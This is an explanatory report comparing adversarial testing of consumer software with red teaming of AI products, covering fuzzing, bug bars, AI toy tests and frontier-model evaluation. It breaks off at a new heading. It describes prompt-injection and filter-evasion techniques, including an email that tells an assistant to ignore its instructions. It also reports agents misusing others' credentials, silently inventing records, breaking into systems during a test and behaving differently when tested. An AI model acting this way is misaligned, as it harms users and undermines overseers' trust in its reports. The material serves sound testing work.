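# Adversarial testing before release: consumer software and AI products compared

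## What adversarial testing is, and which products are compared

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a product fail or cause harm, so that its maker finds the weaknesses before attackers or ordinary users do. Software companies test their products this way, car makers crash-test new models, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) took up the practice in the 2020s. Much of the work happens before release, when the public can first buy, download or use the product. AI developers usually call release "deployment".

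Ordinary quality testing checks that a product works as intended. For a website's login form, a quality tester checks that a valid name and password open the account and that a wrong password produces an error message. A form that passes every quality test can still fail adversarial testing, in which the tester types things that no honest customer would. One old trick is to type a quotation mark in the name field, followed by database code containing a condition that is always true. If the site puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database query, the quotation mark ends the name early, the database runs the rest as a command, and the site may open an account without a password. The tester might also send a password a million characters long, or try ten thousand passwords in a minute to see whether anything stops the guessing.

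AI toys show the same gap. In November 2026 the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer watchdog, published its tests of seven toys with chatbots inside. Two of them, sold for children as young as three, kept to suitable subjects at first. According to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, one toy's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes of continued questioning and the other's after 30 to 40, and both ended up in sexually explicit conversation. A short demonstration would probably have found no problem with either.

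### Kinds of adversarial test

A red team is a group of people whose job is to attack a product or an organisation as a real opponent or a careless user might. The official American definition for computer security, in NIST's *red team* glossary entry, is narrower and covers only people authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an enterprise's defences. A penetration test is smaller in scope. Security specialists get permission to break into a particular system within a set time, then report the ways in that they found. Fuzzing is mostly automated. A program generates a very large number of inputs, many of them malformed, feeds them to the software and records the ones that make it crash or misbehave. Many companies also run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws.

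AI developers have borrowed all of this, but they also need some tests of their own because a model's failures are often in what it writes or does, without any crash or break-in. A capability test measures what a model could do in dangerous fields. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) named biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as the fields to track. Testers often reduce the model's protections for these tests, because a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure.

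A safeguard test measures whether refusals, filters and other barriers hold when someone attacks them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how testers of the company's image generators got past the barrier against sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the barrier before release. When testers make many attempts, they often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the forbidden result under a stated definition of success.

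Neither result can replace the other. A model that refuses every request in a test may still have dangerous knowledge that the next successful attack will expose, and a high capability score does not show whether an ordinary user could reach that knowledge. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* therefore calls on AI companies to report results from both before and after they add the protections.

Alignment tests, by contrast, check whether the model itself departs from its instructions or gives a false account of its work. They matter most for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes tests of whether agents get round an explicit prohibition, conceal an obstacle that kept them from finishing a task, delete or expose things they should not, or obey unauthorised requests from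 other agents. OpenAI also monitors models in real use and has AI "auditor" agents vary a task repeatedly to look for misbehaviour. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Traditional software has little comparable behaviour to test for. Although a flaw in a browser can let an attacker steal a password, the browser does not search for passwords itself to complete a task.

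Any of these tests can draw on red-team exercises. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish manual red teaming, in which people write the attacks, from automated red teaming, in which a model or a template generates them. OpenAI has combined the two by having people find a first set of attacks and a program generate more from them. The developer then publishes some of its findings in a system card, a document that describes how it tested a model and the results. Some developers also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

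### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from the Prussian army. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) starts the history with Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. Such games were meant to test a plan by having somebody try to defeat it.

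The method spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency (NSA) set up red teams to assess classified systems. In the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. The NSA played the enemy in Eligible Receiver 97, a Pentagon exercise in June 1997 that included mock cyberattacks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Department of Defense created formal red-team units, and security testers widened their scope from computers to buildings and staff. A red team might pick a lock or phone an employee under a false name.

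OpenAI dates its external red teaming to the 2022 launch of DALL-E 2, an image generator, although Ahmad and colleagues mention preliminary risk assessments for two earlier models, GPT-3 and Codex. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues describe as the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in collaboration with its developer.

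The meaning of "red team" has shifted. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies mostly attack a finished model with prompts, whereas a red team in the older sense would question the plan before anyone built anything, and would also examine the staff, the incentives and the surrounding systems. They propose that red teams work on a system from the first idea to its retirement. Their complaint describes the term's history fairly, but it does not show that prompt attacks are a poor way to find flaws in a model. Those attacks are also the part of AI red teaming most directly comparable to software testing, where people also attack a product that already runs.

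### The products compared

This report compares three groups of products. The first is ordinary consumer software, which includes operating systems, browsers, phone apps and games. Its makers seldom need government approval before they sell it, and they can usually send fixes over the internet afterwards. The second is products that the law requires to be tested or certified before sale, such as medical devices, cars and children's products. They are a useful contrast because their makers cannot choose to skip the test. The third is AI, which includes frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and the chatbots, coding assistants, toys and other goods that companies make with them.

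An AI model is the trained core that turns an input into an output. An AI product adds an interface, instructions, filters, data and sometimes physical parts, such as a toy's microphone and plush body, and another company often makes it. Ahmad and colleagues draw the same distinction between an "AI model" and an "AI system". A test of one can miss failures in the other, because a filter in the product may block the model's output, and an answer that is harmless in one setting may be harmful in another. For example, directions for lighting a match are unremarkable when an adult asks for them, but may be harmful when a toy gives them to a child.

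In November 2025 PIRG reported that the teddy bear Kumma had explained how to find and light matches and, when researchers prompted it, had talked at length about sex. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI then suspended the bear's maker, the Singapore company FoloToy, for violating its policies. In WTKR's *New report warns parents about popular holiday toys*, R.J. Cross of PIRG said that such toys run on the same chatbots that adults use, and that little-known third parties have to make them fit for children. She would like the AI companies to vet those third parties.

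PIRG's results a year later suggest that the product maker's own work matters a good deal. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* noted improvements in Kumma, while another toy, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. Still, all seven toys in the 2026 tests gave some information about where to find dangerous household objects such as knives or bleach, a PIRG associate said in CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*. AI toys belong to two of the three groups, and a toy can meet the rules about small parts and sharp edges even if nobody has tried to get harmful answers out of it.

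### Three stages in the life of a model

The line between before and after release is fairly clear for a toy, which can't harm a child until it ships. It is less clear for software, because many makers use a staged release, giving a new version to a small group first and widening access if nothing goes wrong. It is even less clear for AI models, because people put a model to serious use well before the public sees it.

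OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, staff train and test the model inside a sandbox, a computing environment that restricts what the model can reach. OpenAI relies on the sandbox and on monitoring at this stage because it knows least about how the model will behave. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an account of the policy by the Chinese technology site IT之家, they may connect it to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, which raises the risk. External deployment is what most people call release. The developer can offer access through a website or an app, which it can later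 withdraw, or publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and keep.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing should not be concentrated at release. It contrasts AI models with cars, toys and medical devices, which undergo crash tests, choking tests and clinical trials before sale because they mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, while it is still on the developer's computers. Thieves could steal it and remove its protections, employees could secretly misuse it, or an agent working inside the company could pursue a goal nobody gave it, possibly even during training. Testing just before release comes too late for all of these risks. METR compares models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which governments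 require strict security long before deployment.

When METR wrote this in January 2025, its argument rested mainly on what future models might do. Events have since supported part of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited staff use of one model exposed failures that the pre-deployment tests had missed. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into another firm's systems during a safety test. The gap between the models staff use and those the public can use may also be large, since Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays reports that some unreleased models are far more capable than public ones.

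METR wants developers to start testing for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread use by staff. It would keep the tests before release, which it considers probably necessary but not sufficient. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades for AI companies from an advocacy group, made the same request of OpenAI. The company's 2025 framework had already partly met it by requiring safeguards before deployment for models above a "High" level of capability, and also during development for those above a "Critical" level. In November 2026 OpenAI also agreed to let four outside evaluators examine its models and systems from within. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access can include checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

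An AI model is therefore already in use for a long period "before release", and a fair comparison with a browser or a car seat requires specifying which part of that period is meant. Two questions remain. How does adversarial testing of AI differ from the testing of other consumer products, at each stage from defining a failure to deciding on release? And is competition the reason for the differences, as people often assume? An AI developer that tests for another month may give a rival a month's advantage, but so may a game studio or a car maker. Competition can therefore explain a difference only if it puts more pressure on AI developers or meets less resistance in their industry.

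## Deciding what counts as a failure

Before testing a product for failures, someone has to decide what counts as one. This is easy for a login form, since nobody should be able to open an account without its password. Software makers have turned many such rules into written scales, and some require products to meet those scales before release. AI developers can use the same scales for break-ins and data theft, but many of their other concerns are harder to write down.

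### Threat models, severity scores and the bug bar

Software teams work out what an attacker might want through threat modelling, a structured exercise usually done while designing the product. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes the steps. The team lists what the system does and which assets it holds, such as photos, card numbers or customers' trust. It then diagrams how data moves between the parts and marks the trust boundaries, where data crosses between areas the team trusts to different degrees, such as the public internet and a private network. Whatever a visitor types into the login form crosses such a boundary on its way to the database.

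For each part of the diagram, the team asks whether any of six kinds of threat applies, which Microsoft abbreviates as STRIDE: spoofing (a false claim of identity), tampering (unauthorised changes to data), repudiation (denying an action one took), information disclosure, denial of service (crashing or overloading the system) and elevation of privilege (gaining powers the system did not grant). Microsoft warns that the checklist can miss design flaws that only someone thinking like an attacker will find.

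The team must also decide how serious each flaw is. *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010* (Sullivan, 2010) uses an invented example to show how badly this can go. A web application has a "blind SQL injection" flaw in its administration page. SQL injection is the login-form trick with the quotation mark, and "blind" means the attacker must infer the data from how the site responds. Under DREAD, a scoring method Microsoft once used, a developer and a tester each give the flaw five marks from 1 to 10 and average them.

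| | Developer | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Damage potential | 5 | 10 |
| Reproducibility | 10 | 10 |
| Exploitability | 2 | 10 |
| Affected users | 1 | 10 |
| Discoverability | 1 | 10 |
| Average | 3.8 | 10.0 |

The developer assumes the attack requires slow, expert work, but the tester knows that free tools automate it. The developer considers how few people use the page, while the tester notes that those people are administrators. They give different scores for damage even though both cite the same reason, that an attacker could read and alter the database. The team would have fixed the flaw before release if the tester had found it first, but might well have shipped the product with it if the developer had.

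Microsoft replaced DREAD with the "bug bar", a table used to rate a flaw as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low based on facts about it. Whoever files the bug picks a STRIDE category and records whether the flaw is on the user's computer or on a server, along with details such as whether the attacker has to log in and whether the damage survives a restart. In the set-up Sullivan describes, a team can raise the resulting rating but not lower it.

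Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)* can be used to score the same flaw again. Altering a server's database is tampering, and the sample rates SQL injection by a logged-in user as Important if it permanently changes data in a feature that is on by default or that reaches more than 10 percent of users. For a special feature with fewer users, a lasting change to data is only Moderate. An administration page is normally on by default, so the flaw is Important. It would be Critical if an anonymous outsider could use it to run code on the server. The developer and the tester could still disagree about whether the page is a default feature, but they could settle that by looking at the product.

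The ratings matter because they can stop a release. *Simplified Implementation of the Microsoft SDL* (Microsoft, 2010) describes the Security Development Lifecycle, which Microsoft has required its own teams to follow since 2004. At the start of a project, the team and a security adviser from outside it agree on a bug bar, such as no known Critical or Important vulnerabilities on release, which the team should never relax afterwards. The adviser reviews the evidence before release and cannot approve a product that misses the requirements unless the adviser and the team reach an acceptable compromise. If they don't, the team has to fix the problems or take the matter to senior executives.

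Teams can still get around the bar, because executives can overrule the adviser and the team can put off fixing some flaws in old designs until the next version. But setting the bar early makes it harder to redefine a serious flaw as a minor one when the deadline is close. Sullivan argues that a team's decision to fix a security bug should not depend on how close the release is, since an attacker will exploit the bug either way. Competition could increase this deadline pressure.

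The usual scale for comparing flaws across companies is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. According to *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, a score of 9.0 or more is critical under the current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 4.0 to 6.9 is medium. *Vulnerability Metrics* also cautions that CVSS measures severity, not risk. A severe flaw in a program that hardly anyone uses may put few people in danger.

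CVSS also works for some failures of AI products. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, that let an outsider extract information over a network. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish cybersecurity catalogue, rates it 9.3, or critical. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) rates it 7.5, or high, a score it attributes to the National Vulnerability Database. Both scores are for an attack that requires no account and no action by the victim. Software experts disagree about severity here because they answer two factual questions differently. According to the metrics in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), the higher score is also based on the harm reaching beyond the flawed component and the attacker being able to alter some data.

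### Three kinds of AI failure

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* extended the company's bug bar to AI in August 2023. Its table covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. Microsoft rates the attack Critical if it can send another user's data to the attacker without any action by the victim, and Important if the victim has to click on something. Microsoft gives harmful content no severity rating. It classes a report of such content as in or out of scope after considering how detailed the model's response was, whether the information was available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. Microsoft uses the table to sort the reports it receives and does not present it as a standard for release.

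The most familiar kind of AI failure is producing content that the developer's rules forbid. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) points out that these rules can hardly be the same everywhere. An assistant for novelists may need to describe crimes that a children's maths tutor should not discuss, and a picture of two people kissing may be innocent or malicious depending on facts outside the picture.

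Refusing a legitimate request is also a failure. A tester who counted only forbidden answers would give a perfect score to a chatbot that refused everything. A login form can accept every right password and reject every wrong one because the two never overlap, but a chatbot may receive exactly the same question from a crime writer and a poisoner. The developer therefore has to decide how many harmful answers to accept to avoid a given number of needless refusals.

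Dangerous capability is a different kind of failure because it concerns what somebody could do with the model's help that they could not do otherwise, even though the model may have done nothing wrong yet. Under Microsoft's content categories, material on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm counts if it contains information that is not readily available to the public, and other malicious uses count if the model greatly reduces the effort or expertise required. To apply such a rule, testers need a baseline, such as what a person could manage with a search engine, and the baseline shifts as more information becomes public. Developers also can't simply treat the knowledge as a defect to remove. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, note that knowledge relevant to cyberattacks or weapons often has safe and legitimate uses as well. OpenAI's "High"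 and "Critical" capability levels are an attempt to set thresholds for such capabilities.

Whether a model's conduct counts as misaligned, meaning that it goes beyond its instructions or misreports its work, depends even more on the circumstances. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a password in a browser, which may be safe on a personal computer but is not on a public one. The tester therefore has to specify which actions are wrong, whose computer it is and what the user has allowed. The equivalent of refusal here is an agent that asks permission before every click, which would break few rules but be of little use.

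The test itself can also change an agent's conduct. Wang and colleagues warn that if testers make exaggerated threats, a model may infer it is in an exercise and "play along", so its bad conduct in the test may not predict bad conduct in use. Conversely, Spelda and Stritecky point to models that could pass every test before release and still break their rules later.

Failures are harder to define for AI models because a model's output varies between runs. In Sullivan's example, the developer and the tester both gave the SQL flaw 10 for reproducibility because the attack worked every time. Suppose a prompt produces a forbidden answer once in 100 tries on average. A tester who tries it 50 times has about a 60 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). If users then send it a million times, they will get about 10,000 forbidden answers. The developer has to decide whether that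 rate counts as a failure, and the answer may differ between rude language and help with a weapon. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a single success may be enough, because a model that solves a dangerous problem once in ten attempts can solve it for anyone willing to keep trying.

### Microsoft's tests of more than 100 products

Microsoft's AI red team has faced these problems across a wide range of products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. The team started in 2018 with conventional security flaws and attacks on older machine-learning models, and has since worked increasingly on harmful content.

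The team describes every attack under the same headings. The *system* is the model or product under test, and the *actor* is the person the tester imitates. *Tactics* are the broad stages of the attack, *techniques* are the methods used, and *procedures* are the exact steps for repeating it. The *weakness* is whatever made the attack possible, and the *impact* is the resulting harm. In the paper's example, the system is an assistant that summarises emails. The actor is a scammer who sends an email with hidden instructions for the assistant to ignore its previous ones and show the user a malicious link. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish their developer's instructions from the text they are processing. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware or steal data.

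The actor can be an ordinary user as well as an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when someone works to extract it, and they criticize most AI safety research for covering only the deliberate case. Their scheme makes a finding repeatable and ties it to a harm, but unlike the bug bar, it has no heading for severity.

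The first of the paper's eight lessons is to start with the harm a product could do in real use and work backwards to the attacks. The choice of tests also depends on the model's abilities. Hiding instructions in base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters, has little point if the model is too small to decode them. A more capable model may decode and obey them, and may be easier to misuse because it follows instructions better.

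Bullwinkel and colleagues also separate red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, so it can only measure harms already defined, whereas a red team can look for new ones. Automation lets the team repeat attacks and estimate how often they work, but people still have to judge many of the results. Using another model as the judge works fairly well for hate speech or explicit sexual content. It is less reliable for medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, so the team has turned to specialists in those areas.

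The team found that simple, handwritten prompts often defeat a model's protections just as well as inputs found by methods that use the model's internal calculations. Real attackers are also more likely to use handwritten prompts, and can combine them with weaknesses elsewhere in the product. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a less common language to discover a product's internal functions, planted instructions that made the model write a script to run those functions, and then ran the script to extract private data.

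In one of the paper's five case studies, the problem was an ordinary software flaw. A product that used generative AI to process videos relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. The testers scanned the product's services, built and uploaded a malicious video playlist file, and watched the responses for details of internal resources. The flaw allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into making requests that the attacker could not make directly. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. The attack did not require fooling the AI model, so a test of the model alone would have missed the flaw.

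Another case study tested an image generator for gender bias. The testers wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their sex, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. No single image is a failure, since there is nothing wrong with a picture of a male boss and a female secretary. Bias appears only across many images, so somebody has to decide what proportion would be acceptable, such as an even split or the proportion in the actual workforce, but Bullwinkel and colleagues do not set one.

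They contrast such harms with conventional security flaws, which they call "reproducible, explainable, and straightforward to assess in terms of severity". Sullivan's example casts some doubt on whether severity is straightforward to assess. His developer and tester are invented, but Microsoft gave up DREAD because such disagreements made it unreliable, and assessing severity became more straightforward once the company had a table for it. Some of the gap between software and AI may therefore close as AI developers write better rules, but rules will not make a model's output less variable or help developers explain why a particular prompt works.

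### "Security theater" and written specifications

Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, a 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues, raised the possibility that AI red teaming is an example. Majumdar and colleagues cite it when they write that the field has no agreed scope, structure or assessment criteria, and that red teaming may sometimes be more of a performance than a way to reduce risk. A company that picks the harms, attacks and pass mark after building a model can truthfully announce that a red team tested it, but outsiders will not know what result would have counted as a failure.

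For Majumdar and colleagues, a good deal depends on whether the company then tracks the problems, ranks them, fixes them and checks that the fixes have not caused new ones. The FFmpeg case meets most of these criteria, since the engineers repaired a specific flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no comparable repair for the image generator.

Spelda and Stritecky more broadly accuse AI companies of using red teaming to support safety promises that no such test can guarantee. They borrow the argument from software testing. Each yes-or-no branch in a program can double the number of routes through it, so 30 successive branches can produce more than a billion routes. Testers can try only a sample and must guess about the rest, as they must with the possible requests to a chatbot. This is a good reason to distrust any guarantee based on testing alone. But it applies equally to operating systems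 and chatbots, so it cannot show that AI red teaming is more theatrical than other testing.

Wang and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI think research on red teaming focuses too much on abstract social biases and ethical principles. To tighten the choice of harms, they want testers to try to make a product breach its written safety specification, with a definite task and a measure of what counts as a breach. The measure need not be a simple pass or fail. Testers should also examine the whole product, including its interface, its tools and the monitoring meant to catch abusive users. They should look for gaps in the specification too, because a product without a clear policy on hate speech might refuse some of it and amplify the rest.

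The specification for an AI toy, for example, might forbid sexual content at any point in an hour of conversation and forbid directions to matches, knives or bleach. Testers would then know that they had to keep talking for an hour, long enough to expose the two toys whose safeguards wore down in PIRG's tests. Microsoft has been drafting similar guidelines for chatbots that talk to users in distress, with help from experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the guidelines contain scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky responses, and possible harms to the user, listed by severity.

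The remedy largely answers the complaint that testers are loose in choosing which harms to test for and ignore the product around the model. It does less to answer the complaint that testing is for show, because the company still writes its own specification. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may benefit from an addictive AI product even if it is unhealthy for some users. Such a company could write a lax specification and pass it honestly. They also concede that tests against a developer's policy may not capture risks to society as a whole, for which researchers would need a separate standard of harm. They add that open-weight models are difficult to test because users can retrain them to remove the protections.

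A specification also needs to set out what happens when a product breaches it. Microsoft's bug bar works as a release rule because it links a rating to a decision, whereas Wang and colleagues do not say which breaches should stop a release. A direct copy of the bug bar might not work for forbidden content. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing a given output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. A chatbot's maker therefore can't expect to meet a rule that the chatbot must never give a certain answer. A workable rule would have to state how often a failure may occur and how much effort an attacker must make to cause it. It would also have to fix the set of attacks, because testers can raise or lower the failure rate by choosing different ones.

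The timing that Majumdar and colleagues object to is harder to change. They want developers to decide, before building a system, what it must not be allowed to do. A toy maker can do that because it knows its customers are children. The developer of a frontier model can write some prohibitions in advance, but it may not know what the model can do until after training and testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their red team often has to define new categories of harm when models show new abilities. An AI developer's list of failures therefore comes partly from testing, whereas Microsoft's software teams could agree on their bug bar when the project began.

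## Searching for failures automatically

Once a team has decided what counts as a failure, a program can do much of the searching. Software companies have used such programs for years, and AI developers now use similar ones to test their models. In both cases, the program generates an input, runs the product, checks the result and uses the most promising inputs to make new ones. The two cases differ mainly in how reliably the program can detect a failure and how well testers can estimate what it has missed.

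### Fuzzing step by step

The simplest fuzzer feeds a program random bytes, which the program usually rejects at its first check. A coverage-guided fuzzer gets further because it records which parts of the code each input reaches. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual for a widely used fuzzer from an open-source compiler project, explains the process. The tester writes a fuzz target, a short function that passes any string of bytes to the code under test, such as an image decoder. The tester should also supply seed inputs, for instance a variety of small image files. The fuzzer mutates a seed at random, perhaps by changing one byte, deleting several or splicing two files together, and runs the program on the result. If the new input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input that caused the crash.

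The manual's toy example is a program that crashes only when its input begins with "HI!". Three random bytes would match about once in 16.8 million tries (256 × 256 × 256). But the program checks one character at a time, so an input that begins with H reaches a new line of code. The fuzzer keeps that input and next has to find only the I. In the sample run, the fuzzer reached new code at the 144th, 157th, 1,345th and 1,696th inputs and crashed the program soon afterwards.

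Some memory errors do damage without crashing the program, so testers usually add a "sanitizer", a tool that forces a crash whenever the program touches memory it should not. This helps the fuzzer detect those errors, but it can still miss failures that don't cause a crash, such as a banking app showing one customer another customer's balance.

A single flaw can produce hundreds of crashes, which then have to be sorted. *ClusterFuzz* (2019), a set of slides from the Black Hat security conference, describes how Google automates the sorting. Google's system removes duplicates, shrinks each crashing input to the smallest version that still causes the crash, and searches the program's history for the change that introduced the flaw. It then files a report, retests the flaw daily and closes the report once the crash stops. At the time, people still wrote the fuzzers and fixed the flaws.

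Sorting the reports from an automated search can greatly reduce their number. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) examined reports filed from April to September 2026 on V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript code from websites. A specialised fuzzer called Fuzzilli filed 316 reports, of which 178 were labelled "vulnerability". Only 37 of those 178 remained after Groß removed duplicates, reports of intended behaviour and reports that had led to no fix.

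Google also runs OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source software, which many consumer products include. According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, by May 2025 the service had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,311 projects in September 2025. A typical project yields only about one bug for every 50 builds, but the service still fuzzes daily because new code brings new flaws. In an earlier analysis of about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs, which Shirai and colleagues cite, recent changes had introduced 77 percent of the bugs.

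### Estimating what the fuzzer has missed

Software can still have serious flaws after years of fuzzing. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes GStreamer, a program that many Linux computers use to open media files. OSS-Fuzz had tested it for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in December 2024. The fuzzers reached only about 19 percent of its code.

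Fuzzers can also miss flaws in code that they reach. In another of GitHub's examples, a fuzzer ran one function of a web server 1,910 times without a crash, although the function would divide by zero if a certain field held exactly 4,312. That value leads to no new code, so coverage does not guide the fuzzer toward it. Fuzzers also tend to stop each run after a few milliseconds and limit the size of inputs, so they miss flaws that need seconds of running or gigabytes of data. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* describes how attackers exploited a severe flaw in an image library used by Chrome and Safari; Google's fuzzing had not flagged the flaw.

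Testers would therefore like to know how much remains. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, took an answer from ecology. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest will see some species many times and others once, and the number seen once is a good guide to how many are still missing. For a fuzzer, each input is an insect and each distinct path through the program is a species. If *n* inputs have revealed *f*₁ paths exactly once each, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input reveals a new path is

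*f*₁ / *n*

To see why, we can set aside one of the *n* inputs at random and treat it as the next input. Its path is missing from the others only if the fuzzer saw that path exactly once, and the chance of picking such an input is *f*₁/*n*.

Böhme tried this on a program for reading JPEG images. After 12 hours the fuzzer had generated 63.6 million inputs and reached 447 paths only once each, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 1 in 142,000. After a day it had generated 124.8 million inputs and reached 95 paths only once each, which lowered the estimate to about 1 in 1.3 million. The program had not crashed. Since a first crash would be a new behaviour, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one.

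That ceiling applies only to inputs this fuzzer could make from its own seeds. The fuzzer also changes what it generates as it learns, which biases the estimate. Böhme found the errors fairly small in tests on six programs. The larger problem is that attackers choose their inputs differently. A fuzzer is unlikely to generate 4,312 by chance, but an attacker who has read the web server's code may try it first.

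### AI models as testers of ordinary software

AI models can also read code, though at first Google used them mainly to help its fuzzers. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reports that an AI-written fuzz target exposed a flaw that had probably existed for two decades and that existing human-written targets could not have reached.

By 2026 AI agents were searching the code themselves. Groß compared Fuzzilli with Big Sleep, an agent that reviews each day's changes to V8 and writes a test case for any flaw it finds. Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities in the six months, counted the same way as Fuzzilli's 37. About 25 percent of the bugs overlapped, but this comparison tends to miss overlaps. Experiments by Groß's team on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put the figure at roughly 60 percent. Either way, each tool finds many flaws that the other does not, and Groß advises software makers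 to use both. He draws no conclusion about cost per flaw because nobody has yet tuned either system for it.

The two methods also work well together. An AI model can build a valid ZIP archive with a suspicious file inside, and a fuzzer can try variations of it very quickly. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports that AI agents and a fuzzer together found seven flaws in a benchmark that neither found alone.

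The effect on Chrome as a whole has been large. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Chrome versions 149 and 150 contained fixes for 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. One agent found a flaw more than 13 years old that could have let an attacker who had taken over part of the browser read files on the user's computer. Later versions also had many fixes, with 370 listed in Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) for version 151, from July, and 230 in its September update for version 153.

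Google's AI tools now examine every change to Chrome's code within a day. In May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching the public version. Google can run a model over the same code repeatedly, because each run may find different flaws. A separate "critic" agent checks the findings, using information about which parts of the browser should trust each other.

False alarms are the main drawback of AI scanners. A fuzzer's report comes with an input that crashes the program, so it is almost always right. Kilian and Ingram (2026) warn in *From Finding to Fixing* that AI scanners often report flaws that don't exist, so people have to check the reports. Google's security firm Mandiant uses a chain of agents to map a program, propose possible flaws and challenge each other's proposals, but its consultants still reproduce every confirmed flaw by hand. Even so, the system found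 more than 100 verified, serious flaws in two days during one investigation, according to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026).

It is harder to tell how often this work finds a flaw before attackers do. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities that people found with AI's help and disclosed in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent. That is about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general, so it mostly reflects how few flaws attackers ever use.

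Publishing a flaw can also help attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes a flaw in remote-access software that an AI agent found and attackers were using within four days of its disclosure. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably AI-discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of the others. Google's researchers attribute much of this difference to people often pointing the agents at the most sensitive code. When an agent catches a flaw before release, as with the 20 or so in Chrome, attackers don't get the chance to exploit it.

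### Automated red teaming

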